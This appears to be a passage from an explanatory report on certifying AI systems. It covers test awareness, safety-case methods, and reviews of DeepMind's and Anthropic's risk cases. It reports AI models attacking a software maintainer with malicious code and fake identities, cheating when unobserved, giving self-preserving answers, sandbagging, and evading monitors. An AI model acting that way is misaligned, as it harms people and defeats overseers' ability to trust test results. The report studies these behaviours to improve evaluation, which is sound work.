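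In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. At the time, investigators couldn't tell to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it did, the attack might be weak evidence of how the model would treat people it knew to be real.

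The institute then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recorded whether models attacked, read their reasoning, and separately asked them about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

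This makes it hard to dismiss the attack as a harmless move in a game. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed nobody was real, telling it that the people were real should have reduced the attacks, unless it didn't believe the statement. Disbelief is hard to rule out in a simulation, where the statement is false.

The results for newer models are more ambiguous. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic had seen something similar in September, when it ran Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through a simulation of another incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.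 According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The attack rate alone can't show whether a model recognizes tests. Suppose an older model attacks in 20% of runs and a newer one in 5%. The newer model may have become safer everywhere. Or it may suspect a test in three quarters of the runs and never attack in those, but still attack in 20% of the rest, which also gives 5% overall. In the second case, it would be as dangerous as the older model whenever it believed the situation was real.

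Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers. Newer models do not always do better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out these attacks more often than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### How far awareness changes behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results, an evaluator has to change that awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. The simplest way is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempted models to cheat by taking a shortcut, and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version,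 Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

The author calls the findings very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work, and this comparison used a single task. But the two versions differed greatly, which suggests that an evaluator can't assume a new version responds to tests as the last one did. The 34% may underestimate the behaviour in real use, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some runs even without the added line.

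Other researchers change a model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness cut its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering away from awareness left the rate nearly unchanged. The second result doesn't establish that awareness hadn't distorted the original rate, because only 0.8% of the original answers contained words associated with awareness, so there may have been little to suppress. Steering towards awareness raised that share only to 5.2%. This rise is too small to explain a fall of 17 percentage points, so either the awareness was mostly unspoken or the steering had side effects.

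What the model thinks the test is for also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention a test, and ran each one 500 times. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety.

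The refusal rate across all runs was 44.7%. If suspicion caused the whole difference and real users never made the model suspicious, the test would overstate refusals in real use by ten points. But some requests probably look like traps and are also easy to refuse. When each request counts equally, the gap shrinks from 45 to 35 points between runs with no suspicion and runs where the model suspected a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, and ten of the 11 shifted its compliance in the direction they had predicted. But their paper is inconsistent about which direction that was, so the experiment can't confirm that suspecting a safety test makes the model refuse more.

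Earlier studies also conflict. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing models' awareness of being tested changed how often they acted covertly. They also cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. The experiments used different models, behaviours and kinds of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness was measured.

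A certifier therefore needs a measurement of how test awareness changes the behavior of the exact system under test, and developers don't always supply one. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without that estimate, a reader doesn't know whether to adjust the audit's results up or down, or by how much.

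### What the remedies can fix

Fresh test cases deal with tuning and contamination if the supplier sees them only once and the certifier then retires them, but they do little about a model that recognises tests by their style.

Using real customers' messages instead of invented ones, for example, makes a test more realistic and so harder to recognize by its style. Realism matters most in tests for serious harm, but it is also hardest to achieve there, because a scenario that gives an agent a motive and an opportunity for such harm is bound to look contrived. Giving a model access to the real world can also make a test more realistic, but the UK institute's accident shows how dangerous that can be.

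Realistic conditions vary more, which makes it harder to set a pass mark. Since September 2017 the European Union has required new types of car to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. In the road test, it at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because the measurements were uncertain.

For the refund agent, unannounced testing may be the best option. With the shop's permission, the certifier's staff could place real orders over several months and ask for refunds as ordinary customers do. The 300 test conversations would be hard for the supplier or the model to spot among 10 million a year, and the staff could return any money that the agent wrongly paid. The method requires a system already in use, or at least a trial with real customers. It is also unsuitable for any system that could hurt someone before the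 certifier steps in.

If a certifier could tell from a model's internal activity which test cases it had recognised as tests, they could set those cases aside. Donnelly and colleagues checked whether current methods can identify these cases. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to discuss the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using ten probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates the activity into words, and a second model that answers questions about the activity. None of these methods predicted the symbol reliably.

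The symbol does not reliably mark tests. Without special instructions, it appeared in 91% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in none of the answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, even though the original model's output had sometimes included remarks that such requests looked like a test. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about exam-like questions than about safety traps. But exam questions should be the easier case, so the failure is discouraging.

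Steering a model away from awareness of being tested avoids having to sort the cases, but the certifier has to check what else the steering changed. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B this way, its remaining remarks about tests became vaguer, with the share that didn't specify what was being tested rising from 19% to 42%. Fewer remarks about testing don't prove that the model now behaves as it would with real users.

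### Conclusions that survive high awareness

Suppose the refund agent passes all 300 test conversations but remarks in 288 of them, or 96%, that this might be a test. If the certifier can't show that such suspicion is harmless, only the other 12 count as evidence, and the strongest claim they support is a failure rate below 22%. Even that claim may be too strong, because the agent may have suspected a test in some of the 12 without saying so. To get 299 conversations without such a remark at this rate, the certifier would need to run about 7,500.

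The certifier can do better by measuring how suspicion changes the agent's behavior. It could take difficult conversations in which the agent sometimes fails, and run each one with and without a statement that it is a test. If the statement made no difference to an agent that otherwise suspected little, the certifier would have some grounds for counting all 300 passes. If the statement cut failures to a fifth, roughly as for Fable 5.2, the 1% bound on the failure rate would rise to about 5%. That figure assumes that the effect is the same in ordinary conversations and that the agent suspected nothing in the runs without the statement.

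Failures are still informative when an AI suspects it is being tested. An agent that pays a forged claim despite this suspicion can still be fooled, and a model that completes a dangerous task is able to do it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. However, the failure rate in a test may overstate the rate in use, because a model may behave worse when it thinks the people involved aren't real.

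Claims about safeguards outside the model also remain valid if the model can tell which cases are tests. If the payment tool holds every refund above $200 for an employee to review, it does so whether or not the language model believes the customer is real.

Sometimes the right decision is to issue no statement. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

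## How does a safety case argue from tested cases to a claim about deployment?

A certifier who issues a statement has to explain how the test results support it, usually with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and under OpenAI's definition it must also list the remaining risks. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and they have developed notations that lay out each step from evidence to conclusion. These notations help readers find the steps that depend on something nobody tested, though they don't make the evidence stronger.

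### A safety case for the refund agent

One common notation for safety cases is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes trusted facts, such as a test record, and an argument is the rule that connects the two. The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until there is evidence for each one. Every step needs a warrant, a reason to believe that the sub-claims or the evidence are enough to establish the claim above them.

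The top claim for the refund agent might be that version 4.2 will issue refunds that violate policy in fewer than 1% of the shop's conversations over the next three months. The certifier could divide this claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The agent fails in fewer than 1% of the conversations that the test cases represent | 300 test conversations without a failure | A worse agent could have been lucky |
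| C2. The test cases represent the next three months of use | Record of the random draw, and monthly traffic logs | The software dropped conversations with photos before the draw |
| C3. The reviewers recognise wrongful payments | A trial with known wrongful payments mixed in | The known ones may be easier to spot |
| C4. The agent behaves in tests as it does with customers | Paired runs, with and without a statement that it is a test | The agent may suspect a test in both runs |
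| C5. The version in use is the version tested | The supplier's log of changes | The shop can edit the agent's instructions itself |

The warrant is that if all five sub-claims are true, the top claim must also be true. A reviewer can check this by leaving one out. Without C5, for example, the shop could rewrite the instructions next week, and the other four sub-claims wouldn't cover the new version.

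C2 has to be a separate claim because the 300 results can't support it. Suppose 90 of the 300 conversations were disputes and the agent fails only in disputes. By the zero-failure formula, 90 clean disputes are compatible with a failure rate of 3.3% in disputes, or about 1% of all conversations. If disputes rise from 30% to 60% of traffic after Christmas, the same agent could fail in 2% of conversations. The top claim would then be false, even though every test result would be the same. To support C2, the certifier needs other evidence, such as logs showing that the share of disputes has barely changed for two years.

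Evidence for one sub-claim can also change how much evidence another needs. To support C3, the certifier could mix 59 known wrongful payments into the reviewers' pile. If the reviewers catch all 59, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 5% of wrongful payments. But if they miss 5%, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 314 apparently clean conversations instead of 299.

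If a buyer has a 5% doubt about each of the five sub-claims, the total doubt could be as high as 25%. Running more test conversations reduces only the doubt about C1, so even if that fell to zero, the total could still be as high as 20%.

### Counting the doubts that remain

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method around defeaters and described it in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). Goodenough also co-wrote the 1975 paper on reliable and valid test criteria.

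They distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a customer's screenshot of a wrongful payment. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as one tired reviewer having judged all 300 conversations in an afternoon. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even from sound evidence, such as the agent's ability to recognise tests.

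In this method, confidence grows as the certifier removes doubts, not as the agent passes more tests. If the certifier has identified eight doubts about the refund agent and removed five, confidence is written as 5|8, which is a count and not a probability of five eighths. Suppose the three remaining doubts concern photos, Christmas traffic and whether the agent recognizes when it is being tested. Another 300 clean conversations like those already tested would leave the count at 5|8, but a proper test of conversations with photos could raise it to 6|8.

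The count gives equal weight to trivial and fatal doubts, and it depends on how hard the author looked for them. A careless certifier who thinks of only two doubts and removes both can report 2|2. Readers therefore need the list of doubts as well as the count.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, combines CAE with a systematic search for defeaters. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby want each argument step to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. Reviewers can then trace any doubt to a particular claim or piece of evidence. A defeater that the author can't remove may stay only as a residual doubt whose risk someone has assessed and accepted.

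Assurance 2.0 also provides a way to weigh evidence by comparing how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. An agent that fails in 0.1% of conversations has a 74% chance of passing 300 random ones, while an agent that fails in 2% has a 0.23% chance. A clean record is therefore about 320 times as likely from the better agent. But if the worse agent recognises all 300 tests and behaves well in them, the ratio falls below 1 and the clean record no longer supports the claim that the agent is safe.

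### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. Six outside reviewers later examined it using Assurance 2.0. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, reports the results.

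DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to understand and use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both are necessary, lacking either is enough to rule out severe harm from misalignment, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove the much harder claim that the model has good intentions.

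The evidence for the second branch came from proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous behaviour. Five of these tasks tested stealth. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces, and avoid later detection. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. The other three involved long-term strategic rule-breaking, patterns in the oversight, and influencing people's decisions.

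Eleven more tasks tested situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the cover-up and monitor-evasion tasks and failed most of the situational awareness tasks. Results were less reassuring on the task about influencing decisions, where the models tested swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without detection. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and expected this to hold for immediate successors within four months.

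DeepMind also acknowledged that the human scores used for comparison came from very few people and that the pass thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. It added that the tasks might be too hard or too specific to predict real sabotage. The model might also have underperformed, either because it held back deliberately (sandbagging) or because the software around it didn't bring out its full ability.

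### What the outside reviewers found

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and they praised DeepMind for publishing both the case and the tests. They also found the case unusually open about its possible defeaters.

The reviewers' first problem was that the case's scope was unclear. DeepMind said that it covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The case didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or its tools and memory too. They described the full system as having 11 components, of which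 DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that a misaligned AI would need top human-level stealth to sabotage a company, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing so. Two software failures had caused serious damage without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

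Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike incident caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Both incidents show that one change can get through ordinary controls and cause enormous damage, although they were accidents and don't show that a saboteur could have planned them. This weakens the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If a reader is only 70% sure of that premise, DeepMind's argument can't support its conclusion with more than 70% confidence, even if the tests of those abilities are perfect.

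The reviewers recommended showing that the model lacked both abilities, instead of at least one. A model with little situational awareness might, for example, get the information it needs from its instructions. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to lower the stealth requirement or provide better evidence that oversight works.

To weigh the test results, they asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They didn't publish numerical ratios because the judgements would have been too subjective and the results overlapped. They found "moderate" support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

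Much of the gap comes from the choice of test cases. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tasks followed one pattern, so the reviewers counted roughly three distinct tests. A model that had situational awareness could also fail the tasks by giving up too soon or using its tools badly. And most of the tasks took place in one session, whereas a model with memory can learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

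The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. These included the possibilities that AI agents act too fast for humans to oversee and that a developer weakens its controls under commercial pressure. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, so the reviewers assumed that it considered the remaining risks acceptable. But the case is incomplete under Assurance 2.0 because DeepMind neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

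DeepMind had clarified the top claim before the review began. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, expecting oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply.

The review doesn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, the absence of some engineering documents is a less serious fault, but the doubts about the premise and the proxy tasks remain. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method.

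### Conclusions that METR accepted for other reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports judge the argument and the conclusion separately. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR agreed for the models in question, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

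METR thought, however, that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad motives without writing about them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognize tests hadn't distorted the results. METR accepted the conclusion partly because the model was still poor at long, complex tasks and because of experience with earlier models. Anthropic had also shared unpublished evidence, including details of how it trained the models.

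Claude Opus 4.6 was more capable, and METR had more serious doubts about the argument. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, so the results were uninformative unless Anthropic studied how that recognition changed the model's behaviour.

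Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees on whether, with modest improvements to the surrounding software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so, but three had initially said it was likely and two that it was already possible. They revised their answers only after Anthropic contacted them. METR said it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

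In May, METR reviewed a different Anthropic report that relied on the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as saying no. Of the five employees who had first given a higher answer, one never directly said that the model fell short. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its original review, which criticises Anthropic for counting that missing response as a no.

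METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests showed that the model had important limits, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Months of public use provide evidence from situations no tester invented, but a certifier who has to decide before release doesn't have this evidence. It is also weak evidence about rare events. A model with a 2% chance of causing a major incident in any given week would have an 85% chance of getting through eight weeks without one.

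METR had very different levels of access in its more recent reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. For two reviews in November, METR saw extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

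According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Declaring the assumptions

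Two years earlier, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, had proposed a rule for such arguments. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them, and outside experts would review the justifications. For a finished model, they identified three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous tasks either.
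- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

They thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can study what a criminal would try. They saw no clear way to justify them for an AI acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would think of or deliberately fail the tests. DeepMind's case depended on all three assumptions for risks from an AI acting on its own.

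Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to halt development if tests revealed unacceptable danger, or if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They believed many of these assumptions couldn't yet be justified, so the second condition would have stopped much of the work on advanced AI. A milder rule could require only disclosure and forbid developers from using the tests to claim safety when the assumptions lack support.

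METR used a form of declaration in its 2025 review. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its motives. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also interviewed one employee to check the answers and found no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview provides only limited evidence.

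Some assumptions now appear as explicit claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among its main claims. Like C2 in the refund agent's case, this claim requires Anthropic to defend the coverage of its analysis. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. It uses four sub-claims to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Only one concerns the alignment assessment of the models themselves. The others concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and how Anthropic trained the models in question.

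### When testers discover the hazards

A traditional safety case starts with a list of hazards. Engineers work out how a brake or a valve could fail before they build it, and the list stays fairly stable until the design changes. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that some failures appear only in tests that resemble deployment. They propose four reusable patterns for safety cases, which cover hazards found during evaluation, comparisons where no correct answer exists, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on risk thresholds. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

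A safety case of the first type for the refund agent would grow during testing. Suppose a tester finds that the agent pays when a customer pastes in an old chat in which a human employee promised a refund. The certifier would add this hazard to the list, with a sub-claim that the repaired agent resists it and fresh test cases as evidence. The discovery also counts against any claim that the original list was complete. If testers keep finding new hazards every week, the certifier has good reason to expect more, even if the supplier repairs each one.

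A comparison helps when the certifier can't justify an absolute standard. Suppose the shop's staff made 15 wrongful payments in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, and the agent made none in 300. If the agent and the staff were equally reliable, there would be only about a 2% chance that the staff made all 15 errors. This supports the claim that the agent makes wrongful payments less often than the staff, but its errors could still do more harm. A fraudster who finds a weakness in the agent can exploit it thousands of times, while a human employee would probably notice the repeated attempts.

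The pattern for changing systems addresses a problem many AI buyers have. The shop's supplier may build its agent on another company's language model, and that company can update the model without notice. The safety case should therefore state which changes would invalidate it.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

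*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have uncovered the design flaws behind the fire. Instead, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The main contractor, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open".

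AI developers can make both mistakes. DeepMind left defeaters open without assessing their risk, though unlike the Nimrod's contractor it drew attention to them. METR relied on weeks or months of safe public use, which resembles the argument from the Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying. But METR stated how much its conclusion depended on that record, and still criticised the rest of the argument.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand, so that their writers would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. Eliminative argumentation has a similar purpose, because it requires writers to list reasons for doubt before they can claim any confidence.

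Another reply is to have someone else argue that the system is not safe to deploy, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this with DeepMind's system. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the main steps of a safety case. These challenged DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about how the company manages safety. They also recommend that reviewers list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list, and that the company, not named employees, be the author of a safety case, since people find it hard to criticise a colleague's work.

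A reviewer who wants to find faults can be biased too, and may treat every missing document as a danger. Letting the developer respond over several rounds would help correct this, but the DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round. A developer eager to release a model may not wait that long. A quicker check could still be useful, because many of the reviewers' later concerns came up when they first read the case. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing information before spending more time on it.

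## How should a certificate report what was not tested?

A good safety case lists the doubts that remain, and the outside reviewers faulted DeepMind's for leaving some of them unassessed. But the shop owner will probably read only the certificate, which may be a page long. If it reads only "passed", the owner can't know that the certifier never tested a conversation with a photo. Accountants, security evaluators and car engineers also vouch for things they could only partly check, and they have developed ways to report what they couldn't.

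### Audit opinions with exceptions

Accountants word their conclusions more or less strongly depending on how much work they did. When they report on something other than past accounts, such as a company's emissions, they can follow IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, which has two levels of assurance. According to a guide by Ciferi, reasonable assurance is comparable to a full audit and leads to a positive conclusion, for example that the company has prepared its figures properly. Limited assurance takes less work, mainly inquiries and analysis, and leads to a negative conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the figures are wrong.

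The negative form would suit a certifier who picked the refund conversations by judgement, since it claims nothing about the failure rate. It can also hide how little the certifier tested. A certifier who tests only 20 random conversations can truthfully use it, though an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20. Readers therefore need to know how thorough the testing was. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports on AI developers to follow a standard structure that includes the scope, the reasoning and the AI Assurance Level.

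Auditors of company accounts also change the heading of their opinion when they find a serious problem or can't get enough evidence. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* has three such headings, and the choice between them depends on whether the problem is "pervasive". The table applies the same scheme to the refund agent.

| | Problem confined to part of the agent's use | Problem that could affect most of its use |
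|---|---|---|
| The certifier found too many failures | Qualified opinion: the agent fails too often in chargeback disputes | Adverse opinion: the agent fails too often in every category |
| The certifier couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: nobody tested conversations with photos | Disclaimer of opinion: the agent recognised almost every test |

A problem is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, it isn't confined to particular items or could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps this definition. Applying it to an AI system isn't straightforward, because the untested conversations with photos are only 4% of the shop's total but could contain about four times as many failures as the 1% bound allows in all the others.

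An auditor who lacks evidence about one area writes that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of that gap, and explains why the evidence was missing. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Under the same rule, a certifier who couldn't tell whether the agent behaves differently in tests couldn't write "lost parcels: passed" anywhere in the certificate.

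The supplier may also cause the gap. Suppose that after the certifier has started work, the supplier refuses to hand over the conversations with photos. An auditor in the certifier's position would have to ask the supplier to reconsider, inform its board, and look for another way to get the evidence. If that failed, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion or, if the possible effects were pervasive, withdraw or disclaim.

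### Security certificates that name the product and the attacker

Governments and companies that buy smart cards, firewalls or operating systems often ask for a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The supplier first writes a "security target", which identifies the product and version, the threats the product should withstand, and the assumptions about where customers will use it. The certificate applies only to that version in the configuration the evaluators examined.

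The evaluators also search for weaknesses and rate how much time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker would need to exploit each one. The product fails if an attacker of the agreed strength could succeed. If only a stronger attacker could, the evaluators record a residual vulnerability. A refund certifier could likewise note, for example, that a tester who knew the shop's internal procedures obtained a wrongful refund after three days of trying. But Common Criteria evaluators usually put these details in a confidential report that the buyer doesn't see.

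A certificate's scope can depend heavily on its assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, at a fairly high level of assurance. But the requirements behind the certificate assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. A company that connected Windows 2000 to the internet was outside those assumptions. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer had to open a separate technical document to learn about these limits.

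### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, an international standard for cars published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one and then redesign the function or restrict its use. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because engineers can't write tests for situations they haven't thought of.

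Engineers look for these scenarios by driving long distances on ordinary roads and running randomised simulations. Each discovery turns an unknown hazard into a known one. To argue that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough, they set a target rate of hazardous events before the test. If the target is less than one event in 100,000 hours, the zero-failure bound requires about 300,000 hours with no such event. They also monitor the cars after release, because the test drives may have missed conditions that customers will encounter.

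This lets the certificate's author report more than the fact that an unknown part exists. It works only if the test drives resemble real use, and it requires a long record without failures. If failures do occur, their pattern also gives information about the kinds of failure that have not yet appeared.

### Estimating how often a new kind of failure will appear

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to extract this information, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a certifier draws 1,000 conversations at random and an early version of the refund agent fails in 40 of them. Reviewers sort the failures into 20 types. Three types occurred six times each, five twice each, and 12 only once each.

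Let pᵢ be the probability that a random conversation shows failure type i. The expected number of types that occur exactly once in n conversations is the sum over all types of:

n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

A type is still unseen after n conversations with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, and the next conversation then shows it with probability pᵢ. The chance that the next conversation shows a new type is therefore the sum over all types of:

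pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^n

Dividing the first expression by n gives almost exactly the second. They differ only by one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for rare types. The certifier can therefore estimate the chance of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of conversations:

12/1,000 = 1.2%

There is also an intuitive way to see this. Any of the 1,000 conversations could have been drawn last. For 12 of them, the last conversation would have shown a type that the other 999 did not contain. (This assumes that each conversation shows at most one type of failure.)

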